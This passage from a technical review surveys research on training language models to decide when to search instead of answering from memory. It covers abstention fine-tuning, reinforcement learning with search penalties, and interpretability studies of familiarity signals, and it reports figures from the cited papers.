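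The labels probably explain much of this. The training set had 36,020 answerable questions and 1,770 unanswerable ones, so about 95% of the examples required an answer, including many whose answers Pythia could not recall. This is close to training on the true answer to every question. Kusuma and colleagues also object that 94.7% of the questions that would be unanswerable under IDK's rule did have answers in the pretraining documents. That matters for establishing what a model has seen in training, but it matters little for the search decision, since a model that cannot recall a fact needs to search even if the fact was in those documents.

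### The correct answers that training loses

All these methods make a model withhold some answers that would have been right. T5-Large lost 22% of its correct answers on Natural Questions, and ConfQA lost 39% on DBpedia. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports similar losses from training models to say "I don't know". Accuracy fell from 45.05% to 28.57% on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions.

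They identify two causes. The first is that some pairs of questions have almost the same internal representation in the model but opposite labels, so the model learns to decline both. This is a risk with matched pairs such as the two questions about Dominik Hasek. The second is that labels become outdated during fine-tuning. After a short round of training on the facts that Llama-3-8B knew best, its accuracy rose on 69% of the questions it had been getting right less than half the time.

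As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues propose running such a trial round first and dropping any unknown question on which the model improves. From the rest, they keep the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown ones with the least consistent answers. This removes many contradictory examples but leaves fewer from the uncertain band, where the model most needs practice in deciding whether to search.

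Fine-tuning also fails to catch some false answers, and these never trigger a search. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) examines errors that draw on real associations, such as giving the city where someone worked as their birthplace. After training on 1,000 of these errors paired with refusals, along with 1,000 correct answers, models refused only 33% of new questions of this kind.

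A search can recover an answer the model withheld, but it may also return a wrong answer or none. On CRAG, ConfRAG used retrieval for the 56.2% of questions that ConfQA was unsure about. Assuming ConfQA answered the rest as it did when Huang and colleagues tested it alone, retrieval answered 22.9% of all questions correctly (41% of those it received) and 19.1% wrongly, and left 14.2% unanswered. The whole system answered 62.3% correctly, only 3.6 points more than the original Llama did from memory. Huang and colleagues note that many CRAG questions require reasoning over the retrieved results and that their retrieval system was simple.

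On SimpleQA, by the same calculation, retrieval succeeded on 78% of the questions sent to it. ConfRAG answered 77.2% of all questions correctly. The original Llama answered only 20.0% correctly, so using retrieval put few correct answers at risk.

Very small models have even less to lose by searching instead of relying on memory. *Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate the successful searches of Qwen3-32B on HotpotQA. The small model scored 47.9 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 60.3 for the large one. The large model had sometimes relied on its own memory, and the small one copied this without having the same knowledge. Removing training examples that relied on memory, such as those with phrases like "I remember", raised the small model's score to 57.6.

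They then took the search queries each model was most confident about and had it answer them from memory instead. Replacing 10% of the queries lowered Qwen3-32B's score by only 0.6 points. Replacing 5% lowered the small model's score by 4.8 points, and the score of a version trained by another method by 9.0. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that small models search for every fact. Their scores don't penalize searching, but a model with so little reliable knowledge could skip few searches without losing accuracy.

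## Reinforcement learning with a price on each search

Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to decide before training which examples should contain a search. In reinforcement learning, the model learns when to search from its own attempts, some with a search and some without. The developer doesn't have to write trajectories but must decide how to score the attempts. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, the model learns to search almost every time. Subtracting points for each search can correct this, but it can also produce a model that never searches.

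### The training loop

Most later methods build on the loop in *Search-R1*, which has four steps:

1. The software puts a question into a template. The template tells the model to reason, to search if it finds that it lacks some knowledge, and to write its final answer between markers.
2. The model writes an attempt. Each time it finishes a query, the software adds three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and lets it continue.
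3. A simple rule compares the final answer with the answer key and gives 1 point for an exact match and 0 for anything else.
4. The training algorithm makes the tokens the model wrote in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Loss masking leaves out the returned passages.

The fourth step needs a standard for what counts as a high score. One algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network to predict the score. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) instead compares several attempts at the same question. The advantage of attempt i is

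A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where r_i is the attempt's own reward. A positive advantage makes the attempt's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, four with a search and four without. Three of the attempts with a search are correct, as are two of those without. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. The average advantage is +0.26 for attempts with a search and −0.26 for those without, so the update makes the model more likely to search on similar questions.

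*Search-R1* trained models on Natural Questions and HotPotQA and tested them on seven question sets. The best version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 43.1% correctly. An untrained version that always received three retrieved passages answered 30.4%, and a version trained by reinforcement learning without a search tool answered 27.6%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the best result with PPO, the paper's default algorithm, was 32.5%, compared with 27.0% for the untrained version with passages.

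They prefer PPO because GRPO learned faster but its reward collapsed in long runs. GRPO's final accuracy was about one point higher on three of the four models they compared, but on the fourth, PPO reached 43.1% and GRPO 35.0%. MASH, SAAS and AdaSearch, later methods designed to reduce searching, all use GRPO.

### Why a reward for correctness leads to constant searching

The template in *Search-R1* suggests searching only when the model lacks some knowledge, but the reward does not enforce this. During the first 100 steps of training, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses became shorter as it dropped filler words. They then grew longer because it searched more and more.

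The GRPO formula shows why this is likely to happen. When searching helps on a question, attempts that search earn a higher average reward, as in the example above, so training pushes the model towards searching. When the model answers correctly either way, every attempt earns 1 point and every advantage is zero, so the model doesn't learn to avoid the unnecessary search. Only questions on which the search results mislead the model push it towards answering from memory.

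Tang and colleagues measured the effect by training a search model and rewarding it only for correctness. By step 50, the model searched in almost every attempt. The share of its searches made after it had already found enough evidence also rose throughout training, to about half.

They also tested three finished models trained this way, and all three searched for every question they could have answered from memory. Only 13% to 16% of searches in these tests were redundant, but under a different definition, which counted a search as redundant if the model's own answer to the query agreed with the retrieved passages. The estimate that half of searches are redundant therefore depends on the definition, but the models clearly stopped answering directly.

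The limit on searches can determine how many the model makes. The *Search-R1* model that Gul and colleagues trained made about three searches per question on both HotPotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the limit was three.

### What a price changes

Suppose a correct answer still earns 1 point, but each search multiplies the reward by λ, a number between 0 and 1. As before, p is the chance that the model answers correctly from memory and s the chance that it does so after one search. On average, the two options are worth:

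- answering from memory: p
- searching once, then answering: λs

The model should answer from memory when p is greater than λs. With λ = 0.5 and s = 0.8, the threshold is 0.4, compared with 0.8 if there were no penalty for searching. This is the general decision rule with no penalty for errors and a search penalty of (1 − λ)s, which is 0.4 points here.

The penalty compounds when a question needs several searches. If the model needs two searches to reach the same 80% accuracy, searching is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 points, so it should guess from memory whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right. After some tuning, Gul and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 for Natural Questions, where one search is usually enough, and a milder 0.8 for questions that combine several facts.

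### Why a small fixed penalty can have a large effect

The simplest penalty deducts a fixed amount from the reward for every search. When Tang and colleagues tried this, accuracy was lower than with no penalty, the number of searches fell sharply, and training collapsed at around step 250. GRPO runs in *Search-R1* collapsed without any penalty, so the penalty may not be the only cause of the collapse. But the sharp fall in searches suggests that the model had stopped making searches it needed.

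Lin and colleagues tried a small penalty on Qwen2.5-3B, taking 0.05 points off a correct answer for each search. Searches fell from 1.64 to 0.77 per question, and accuracy fell from 38.1% to 33.2%. The penalty should have changed little, because for a single search the model should still search unless p is above 0.95s. Raising the penalty fivefold, to 0.25, had only a small further effect, with 0.67 searches per question and 32.1% accuracy.

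GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains both results. Suppose all eight attempts at an easy question are correct, and four of them searched once. With a deduction of 0.05 per search, the rewards are 0.95 with a search and 1 without, the standard deviation is 0.025, and the advantages are −1 and +1. With a deduction of 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.125 and the advantages are still −1 and +1, so the size of the deduction makes no difference on questions like this. Training therefore discourages searching on easy questions as strongly as it discourages wrong answers on other questions, and the model may also learn to search less on questions that need a search.

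### Counting from the most efficient correct attempt

A fixed price also charges for searches that the model could not have avoided. MASH, the method developed by Gul and colleagues, counts searches from the most efficient correct attempt in the group. If an attempt makes m searches and the most efficient correct attempt made n, a correct answer earns

λ^(m − n)

If any attempt answered correctly from memory, n is 0, and with λ = 0.5 a correct answer after one search earns 0.5 points. If every correct attempt searched at least once, n is at least 1, and a correct answer after one search earns the full point. A search therefore reduces the reward only if another correct attempt did not need it.

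This makes the price depend on what the model does in its other attempts. Let k be the number of attempts in the group that answer from memory. The chance that all of them are wrong is (1 − p)^k, and in that case a single search is free. One search, followed by an answer, is therefore worth

s × [(1 − p)^k + λ × (1 − (1 − p)^k)]

The threshold for p rises from 0.40 to 0.57 when λ = 0.5, s = 0.8 and only one attempt answers from memory. A single search carries no penalty if no attempt answers from memory, whatever the value of λ.

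MASH took this reference point from an earlier method called OTC, which Wang (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, combined with both PPO and GRPO. In the version that Gul and colleagues tested, c is the maximum number of searches allowed, and a correct answer earns:

- cos(πm / (2m + c)) if n = 0
- sin(πm / (m + n)) if n is 1 or more

Gul and colleagues allowed five searches, so one avoidable search lowers the reward only from 1 to 0.90, and two lower it to 0.77. They also tried a much harsher rule, OTC-Strict, which gives no reward to an attempt that searched if any other attempt answered correctly from memory.

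The table shows the value of p above which answering from memory is the better choice under each rule. It uses s = 0.8 and groups of 16 attempts, as in Gul and colleagues' experiments, and assumes independent attempts with at most one search each.

| Attempts from memory, out of 16 | λ = 0.5 | OTC | OTC-Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

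Under OTC-Strict, the threshold falls as the model searches less, which favours searching even less, so training can lead the model to stop searching altogether. If every attempt searches, each of the three rules puts no price on the first search, and there is no attempt without a search to show that the model knew the answer. Gul and colleagues' proof about the best policy does not cover this feedback between the model's searching and the price, because it treats the price as a fixed function of the question and the attempt.

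### Getting stuck at one search or none

Wang reports that OTC cut tool calls by up to 68.3% at comparable accuracy. OTC had mixed results when Gul and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-3B. On Natural Questions, the model searched exactly once for every question. On HotPotQA, it answered 19.5% of questions from memory and searched once for nearly all the rest. It almost never searched twice, although many HotPotQA questions require a second search. Its accuracy there was 44.8%, compared with 56.3% for the model trained without a penalty on searches.

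The harsher rules often reduced the number of searches to zero. This happened with OTC-Strict on HotPotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy ended at 27.0% and 10.4%, and with the λ rule on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy was 9.7%.

Training went worse when Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always returned the correct answer. With s = 1 and λ = 0.5, the model should still answer from memory when p is above 0.5. But in every run, under all three rules, it was asking for help on every question within 50 steps. They suggest that asking is an easy strategy to discover. Once the model always asks, the price also vanishes, so the model has no incentive to return to answering from memory. They conclude that their training works only if the search tool makes errors, as an ordinary search engine does.

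To keep training away from both extremes, MASH begins with a warm start, a short round of supervised fine-tuning on attempts with varied numbers of searches:

1. For each of 1,000 questions, the software picks a target of zero, one or two searches at random.
2. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, writes five attempts, and the software makes it search exactly that many times.
3. The software keeps one of the five, choosing a correct one if it can.
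4. The smaller model trains on the 1,000 attempts it kept.

These attempts contain no information about what the smaller model knows, and 35% of them end in a wrong answer. After the warm start, the smaller model tried to search on 66% of the Natural Questions questions it never got right from memory and on 65% of those it always got right, so any skill it later showed in choosing when to search must have come from reinforcement learning.

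### What MASH achieved

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B, which Gul and colleagues trained separately on each question set.

| Training | Natural Questions: correct | Searches | HotPotQA: correct | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search tool | 26.0% | 0 | 26.5% | 0 |
| Correctness reward only | 57.3% | 1.00 | 56.3% | 3.00 |
| OTC, no warm start | 58.9% | 1.00 | 44.8% | 0.81 |
| MASH with OTC | 59.8% | 1.00 | 55.4% | 1.14 |
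| MASH with OTC-Strict | 56.4% | 0.64 | 53.3% | 1.10 |
| MASH with λ | 54.4% | 0.65 | 53.8% | 1.07 |

On Natural Questions, MASH with OTC-Strict skipped the search for 36.4% of questions and got 57.4% of those right. It was about equally accurate (55.8%) on the questions for which it searched once. It correctly answered 20.9% of all questions without searching, about four fifths of the 26.0% achieved by the model trained entirely without search. This is good evidence that it distinguished questions it could answer from memory from those it couldn't.

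With the mild OTC price, the warm start did not produce this behaviour on Natural Questions, and the model still searched every time. The warm start was also not always necessary. Without it, OTC-Strict averaged 0.49 searches per question on Natural Questions, fewer than with the warm start, but its accuracy was 4 points lower, at 52.4%.

On HotPotQA, the warm start mattered more than the choice of search penalty. It raised OTC's accuracy by more than 10 points, mainly because the model learned to search twice for harder questions. Gul and colleagues repeated this experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Models trained with OTC again searched once for every question, and MASH with OTC-Strict was about 3 points more accurate on average.

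These comparisons slightly understate how accurate a model trained with a price can be. Gul and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training. For most methods they reported the version with the highest tool productivity, a score that strongly favours fewer searches, but for the model trained without a price they reported the most accurate version. They note that some versions trained with the λ rule were more accurate than the one they reported.

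### SAAS: trying each question with and without search

A model trained with MASH learns whether a question needs a search only if some of its attempts happen to skip the search. SAAS, from Tang and colleagues, ensures that each question is tried both ways, with four attempts where search is switched off and four where it is available. The results determine which of the three labels described earlier the question gets.

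The reward is the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. When the two match completely, the method also deducts a price that depends on the label:

- "No search": 0.05 points for every search.
- "Need search": 0.05 points for every search beyond the number in the most efficient correct attempt.
- "Undetermined": nothing.

Searching never lowers the score of a wrong answer, so the model cannot raise its score by guessing wrongly with fewer searches. Training also has two stages. In the first, there is no penalty for searching, and the model learns to use the search engine. The penalty starts once the model's accuracy on a set of validation questions stops improving. In Tang and colleagues' run with Qwen2.5-3B, searches then fell from about 2 per question to below 1, and accuracy dipped slightly before levelling off.

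Delaying the search penalty appears to matter a great deal. When Tang and colleagues applied it from the start of training, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%, although searches per question fell only slightly, from 1.13 to 0.95. A model that has not yet learned to search well gains little from searching, so even a small penalty can discourage searching before the model has had enough practice to improve.

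Averaged over seven question sets, SAAS roughly halved the number of searches, and on the largest model cut it by two thirds:

| Model | Correctness reward only | Searches | SAAS | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% | 2.26 | 45.8% | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 2.21 | 52.8% | 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 2.94 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

Each model lost some accuracy, although Tang and colleagues describe this as reducing searches "without compromising accuracy". The loss was largest for the 7-billion-weight model on questions that need several facts. On HotPotQA, its accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.6%.

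The trained models still searched for 46% to 61% of the questions they could have answered from memory. One reason may be that SAAS compares the four attempts with search only with each other, not with the other four. If all four search once and answer correctly, they all earn 0.95 and every advantage is zero. The search penalty has an effect only when some of them happen to search less than others.

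Tang and colleagues also tested HiPRAG, which scores each search step as well as the final answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was more accurate than SAAS (49.8% against 48.7%) but made more than twice as many searches (2.19 against 0.97). It searched for every question the model could have answered from memory.

### AdaSearch: training the decision separately

AdaSearch, from Lin and colleagues, trains the model to answer questions in one stage and to decide whether to search in another. Both stages reward only correctness, with no penalty for each search.

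In the first stage, the model makes ten attempts at each question with a prompt that tells it to answer from memory, and five with a prompt that lets it search. GRPO compares each attempt only with others made under the same prompt, so the model improves both at answering from memory and at answering with search.

Lin and colleagues then measure the model's solve rate on each question and label the question accordingly. In the second stage, the model reads the question, reasons about whether it knows the answer, and writes "yes" or "no". It earns 1 point if this agrees with the label. In use, the model gets the prompt for answering from memory if it writes "yes" and the prompt with search if it writes "no". The developer controls how often the model searches by setting the solve-rate threshold, which is easier to interpret than a price on each search because the effect of a price depends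 on the rest of the group.

Compared with the *Search-R1* method, AdaSearch made 34% fewer searches with Qwen2.5-3B and lost 2.1 points of accuracy. With Llama-3.2-3B, it lost 1.7 points. The model decides only once whether it can answer without searching. If it decides that it can but then fails to recall the answer, it has no search tool. If it decides that it can't, nothing discourages it from searching more often than necessary.

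To test whether separating the decision helps, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with a single reward that added 0.5 whenever the model's choice to search or not matched the label. This version answered 34.1% of questions correctly, 1.9 percentage points less than AdaSearch. Its labels came from the model before training, so outdated labels may account for part of the gap.

The case for using reinforcement learning in the second stage is weaker. Supervised fine-tuning on only the words "yes" and "no" gave an accuracy of 37.0% with Qwen, one point higher than reinforcement learning, and 36.6% with Llama, 2.4 points lower. Reinforcement learning makes the decision easier to inspect, because the model writes out its reasoning first. A judge model classified 44% of AdaSearch's responses as containing explicit reasoning about the model's own knowledge, compared with 7% of those from *Search-R1*.

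Lin and colleagues also compared AdaSearch with IKEA, which keeps a single reward but scores searches differently for right and wrong answers. A correct answer earns a bonus of up to 0.2 points, which shrinks with each search. A wrong answer earns 0.05 points if the model searched and nothing if it didn't. IKEA answered 35.3% of questions correctly with 0.88 searches per question. It was slightly less accurate than AdaSearch but used fewer searches, so the better choice depends on how important it is to limit searches.

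### What the savings are worth

The table compares each method with the same model trained for correctness alone. It shows how much money the method saves for each correct answer it loses, if 1,000 searches cost $5.

| Method | Searches saved per question | Accuracy lost (points) | Saved per lost answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAAS, Qwen2.5-3B | 1.13 | 0.7 | $0.81 |
| SAAS, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 1.5 | $0.66 |
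| MASH with OTC-Strict, HotPotQA | 1.90 | 3.0 | $0.31 |
| MASH with OTC-Strict, Natural Questions | 0.36 | 0.9 | $0.19 |
| IKEA, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.76 | 2.8 | $0.14 |
| AdaSearch, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.56 | 2.1 | $0.13 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.05, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.87 | 4.9 | $0.09 |

The rows from different studies are only roughly comparable. Tang and colleagues allowed up to five searches and Lin and colleagues up to three, so SAAS had more unnecessary searches to remove. Lin and colleagues graded answers by exact match, while the other two teams used a language model to grade them. In Lin and colleagues' tests, AdaSearch and IKEA lost accuracy at almost the same rate, and both did better than the fixed penalty.

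If a correct answer is worth more than a dollar, none of these methods pays for itself through savings on search fees alone. Saving time may be a better reason to use them. AdaSearch's average response was 20% faster than Search-R1's, even though AdaSearch makes a separate decision first.

Training costs depend largely on the number of attempts per question. SAAS makes eight and MASH sixteen. AdaSearch makes fifteen in its first stage, then ten more to measure the solve rate and five for each decision. Searches are almost free on a private copy of Wikipedia. MASH trains for 400 steps with 64 questions per step, which at sixteen attempts per question comes to about 410,000 attempts. If each attempt made one search, a commercial search engine would charge about $2,000.

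SAAS and AdaSearch avoid MASH's warm start and its dependence on a larger model, but they need extra attempts to find out what the model knows. Developers must also tune a setting in each method: the severity of the search penalty in MASH, the number of correct attempts required for a "no search" label in SAAS, and the solve-rate threshold in AdaSearch.

### Larger models on the live web

Most of these results come from models with 3 to 7 billion weights searching an old copy of Wikipedia. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion weights that could search the live web, open pages, run Python code and read files. They counted each of these actions as a tool call. Their main test was GAIA, a set of long tasks that often require several tools.

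On GAIA, OTC reduced calls from 8.26 to 5.01 per task for the model with 9 billion weights, and the success rate stayed at about 40%. For the model with 27 billion weights, calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after step 300 of training, so Ye and colleagues had to test an earlier version. The two smaller models did not collapse this way.

Ye and colleagues describe two routes to such a collapse. If the reward ignores missing evidence, the model can make fewer calls by not looking for evidence. If every attempt in a group makes the same number of calls, the penalty on calls no longer distinguishes between them. They also object that OTC's reference point moves with the model. As the model's attempts become shorter, so does the shortest correct one, which sets a stricter standard for the next attempts.

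CARE-PO replaces the moving reference with a budget for each task that stays fixed throughout training. Before training, a judge model reduces a known successful trajectory to its essential steps. The number of steps becomes the budget, and the judge lists the evidence that those steps should find. The cost of an attempt is

u = calls / budget + share of the listed evidence not found

with repeated calls counted twice. A correct answer then earns

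1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the reward between 0.5 and 1.5, and γ sets how steeply it falls as the cost rises. Wrong answers earn partial credit for evidence found. Ye and colleagues also add the known successful trajectory to every group, so the model never compares only attempts that made no calls.

None of the three models stopped making calls. With a "low effort" tag in the prompt, the 27-billion-weight model succeeded on 57.4% of GAIA tasks with 5.20 calls on average, compared with 51.3% and 10.66 calls before training. For the 9-billion-weight model, more than half of the reduction in calls came from cutting short attempts that had previously run to the 20-call limit, almost all of which had failed. The same model lost accuracy on each of four other sets of questions, most of which needed only two facts. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its accuracy fell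 from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort.

CARE-PO's protection against collapse also removes much of the reward for answering from memory. On a task with a budget of three calls and γ set to 1, a correct answer that finds all the evidence in two calls earns 1.16 points. A correct answer from memory uses no calls but finds none of the evidence, so u is 1 and the answer earns 1 point. A model that already knows the answer can therefore score higher by looking it up.

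## Whether the habit carries over to new questions

A fine-tuning set can cover only a tiny share of the questions people ask. ConfQA's 3,000 training questions, for example, each ask for one attribute of one person, place or thing. A model might learn from these a list of subjects to look up, such as minor footballers or small villages, and need new examples for every new subject. Or it might learn a general response to not knowing, which would also work on subjects absent from fine-tuning. Most of the evidence suggests that models learn the general response, but that this response becomes less reliable as new questions differ more from the training ones.

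### Falling back on a blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how a general response could arise. On familiar training questions, fine-tuning can build on links between question and answer that the model formed in pretraining. On unfamiliar questions those links are missing, so the individual answers are hard to learn. The model can still reduce its loss by learning what the responses to unfamiliar questions have in common. The best it can do this way is a "blind guess", a single distribution of responses for all of them:

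P_unf = the P(y) that minimises Σ loss(P(y), s_i), summed over the unfamiliar training examples

Here y is a response and s_i is the target response to question i. P_unf does not depend on the question, and Kang and colleagues hypothesize that the trained model falls back on it when a new question is unfamiliar.

Suppose a model is trained on questions about birthdays it doesn't know. If the training targets are the true dates, it learns which dates are plausible and will state one of them when asked about another unfamiliar birthday. If every target is "I don't know", it will say that instead. By the same argument, if every target begins with a search call, the model should begin with a search call on new unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues tested training on answers and abstentions but not on searches.

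They used Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and measured how unfamiliar a TriviaQA question was by counting the pretrained model's wrong answers in 12 attempts. They then fine-tuned three versions that differed only in their targets:

- True answers: every question has its correct answer.
- Matched labels: familiar questions have their correct answers, and unfamiliar ones have "I don't know".
- Random labels: the same number of questions have "I don't know", but without regard to familiarity.

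As the test questions became less familiar, the version trained on true answers made more errors, and the version trained on matched labels said "I don't know" more often. The version trained on random labels said it about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The random and matched training sets had the same number of "I don't know" answers, so the matched version must have learned to connect saying "I don't know" with something about the questions.

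Kang and colleagues ran a test on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In the training set, they split the target answers evenly between B and C for unfamiliar questions, and evenly among A to D for familiar ones. On the least familiar test questions, the model's predictions approached an even split between B and C, whatever the correct letter was.

Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and abstained when abstaining earned 0.

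These experiments explain what a model does with a question it knows nothing about, but not what it does with partly familiar questions, where deciding whether to search is hardest. Kang and colleagues also took their test questions from the same collections as the training questions, so a model could have used surface clues, such as obscure-sounding names, instead of its own knowledge.

### Signals of familiarity inside the model

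A model can respond differently when it doesn't know a fact only if its internal activity differs between facts it knows and facts it doesn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a difference in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

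In the middle layers, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One was active on the film title "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented title "20 Angry Men". The same features worked for all four kinds of subject, which is good evidence that the signal itself, at least, is not just a list of topics.

Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether changing these features affected the model's behaviour. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2, the model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and also refused a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature from the weights, refusals became much rarer. They had found these features in the base model, before any chat training, so fine-tuning appears to have connected an existing signal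 to a new response. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples could plausibly connect the same signal to a search call.

The experiment did not test that last step. The added signal was also about twice as large as the model's normal activity in those layers, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, and found a related mechanism. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a person asks the assistant a question. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. For Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replied that it could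 find no definitive record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it named a sport for Batkin anyway, such as chess.

These effects again required large changes, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues take these results to mean that they have found only part of the mechanism. They say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes.

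The same mechanism can also cause hallucinations. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such cases as misfires, in which the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

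Misfires like this would make the model search too rarely. In the matched pair of training examples about Dominik Hasek, the model knows which team he played for but not how many Stanley Cups he won. His name is equally familiar in both questions, so a model that relied on recognising names would answer both from memory.

Models also carry some information about whether a particular answer will be right. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that, just before the model began its reply, tended to be stronger when the reply would be wrong. Given one wrong answer and one right answer, the feature was stronger for the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

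Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, are better at detecting invented details than comparisons of repeated answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to pick out invented names, dates and citations as a model wrote them, using long answers that Claude 4 Sonnet had checked by web search. On Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe scored an invented detail above a genuine one 87% of the time, and training a small adapter with the probe raised this to 90%. Measuring how much the meaning varied between repeated answers achieved 71%.

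The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, which contain no invented names, so they may be detecting a more general sign of error. But a probe trained on one model also worked on other models' answers, and its score usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. It may therefore detect details that would be doubtful for any model, whereas the decision to search depends on one particular model's knowledge.

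A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. Obeso and colleagues used their probe to stop the model and abstain whenever the score crossed a threshold. On SimpleQA, this made the remaining answers more reliable, but a meaningful reduction in errors meant losing about half of the correct answers. They consider the method too unreliable for production. Searching at that point instead of abstaining could recover some of those answers, but they did not test this.

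### New topics

ConfQA tests transfer between topics most directly. Huang and colleagues trained it on DBpedia questions alone, then tested it on CRAG, SimpleQA and questions from IMDb, a film database. Each cell below gives the original Llama's result, followed by ConfQA's.

| Questions | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (training source) | 52.0% → 31.5% | 26.0% → 5.2% | 22.0% → 63.3% | 67% → 86% |
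| IMDb | 44.8% → 32.5% | 21.0% → 4.2% | 34.2% → 63.3% | 68% → 89% |
| CRAG | 58.7% → 39.4% | 25.7% → 4.4% | 15.6% → 56.2% | 70% → 90% |
| SimpleQA | 20.0% → 4.9% | 35.9% → 2.1% | 44.1% → 93.1% | 36% → 70% |

Wrong answers fell by at least 80% on every set. ConfQA kept a larger share of its correct answers on IMDb and CRAG (73% and 67%) than on new questions from DBpedia (61%). It declined to answer most often on obscure subjects and least often on popular ones, as we would expect if it had learned to decline whenever it didn't know the answer.

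SimpleQA is a harder test because many of its questions ask for small details about fairly well-known subjects, such as when Microsoft released Service Pack 3 for Windows Fundamentals for Legacy PCs. ConfQA declined to answer almost all of these questions, so it was probably not relying only on whether it recognized the names. But its number of correct answers also fell by three quarters, which suggests that it was reacting partly to how difficult the questions looked.

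Much of this transfer depends on the instruction to answer only if confident. When Huang and colleagues left it out when testing ConfQA, wrong answers fell by 33% on DBpedia compared with the original Llama, but by only 25% on SimpleQA, 24% on IMDb and 9% on CRAG. The instruction did little without the training, since the original Llama still answered 35.2% of SimpleQA questions wrongly when given it. So the training seems mainly to have taught the model to follow the instruction.

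Transfer to new topics is the best-tested kind, although ConfQA's results are about whether the model abstains, and software then starts the search. A model that makes its own search calls may also learn to search in response to how a question is worded, as some current models do with words that refer to dates.

### New forms of question

ConfQA's results on CRAG also show transfer from simple questions to more complex ones, since CRAG includes questions that require comparing or combining facts. Training on multiple-choice questions transfers less predictably. When Huang and colleagues built ConfQA's training set from MMLU instead of DBpedia, the model gave no answer to 92.7% of CRAG questions and answered only 7.0% correctly.

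Their version of *R-Tuning*, also trained on MMLU, had almost the opposite problem. It answered 25.1% of CRAG questions wrongly, hardly better than the original Llama's 25.7%. On SimpleQA, it raised the share of wrong answers from 35.9% to 41.7%. Huang and colleagues suspect that MMLU is a poor source of training data because it mixes factual recall with reasoning. Lucky guesses among the four options may also add noise to the labels.

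A habit of always searching seems to carry over to new kinds of questions more easily than a habit of searching selectively. Liu and colleagues report that their small models, trained only on HotpotQA to search for every fact, also did well on BrowseComp-Plus and other harder search tests. But a model that always searches does not need to recognise which questions it can answer without searching, so this result gives little evidence about selective searching.

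### Longer answers

In a long answer, a model may know some details and not others, so it has to decide about each one. Huang and colleagues tested ConfQA on three sets of prompts for long answers. They left out the instruction to answer only if confident and asked for as many specific details as possible. On LongFact, which covers 38 subject areas, the share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 67.0%. On AlpacaFact, a set of general requests for facts, the share stayed at about 62%.

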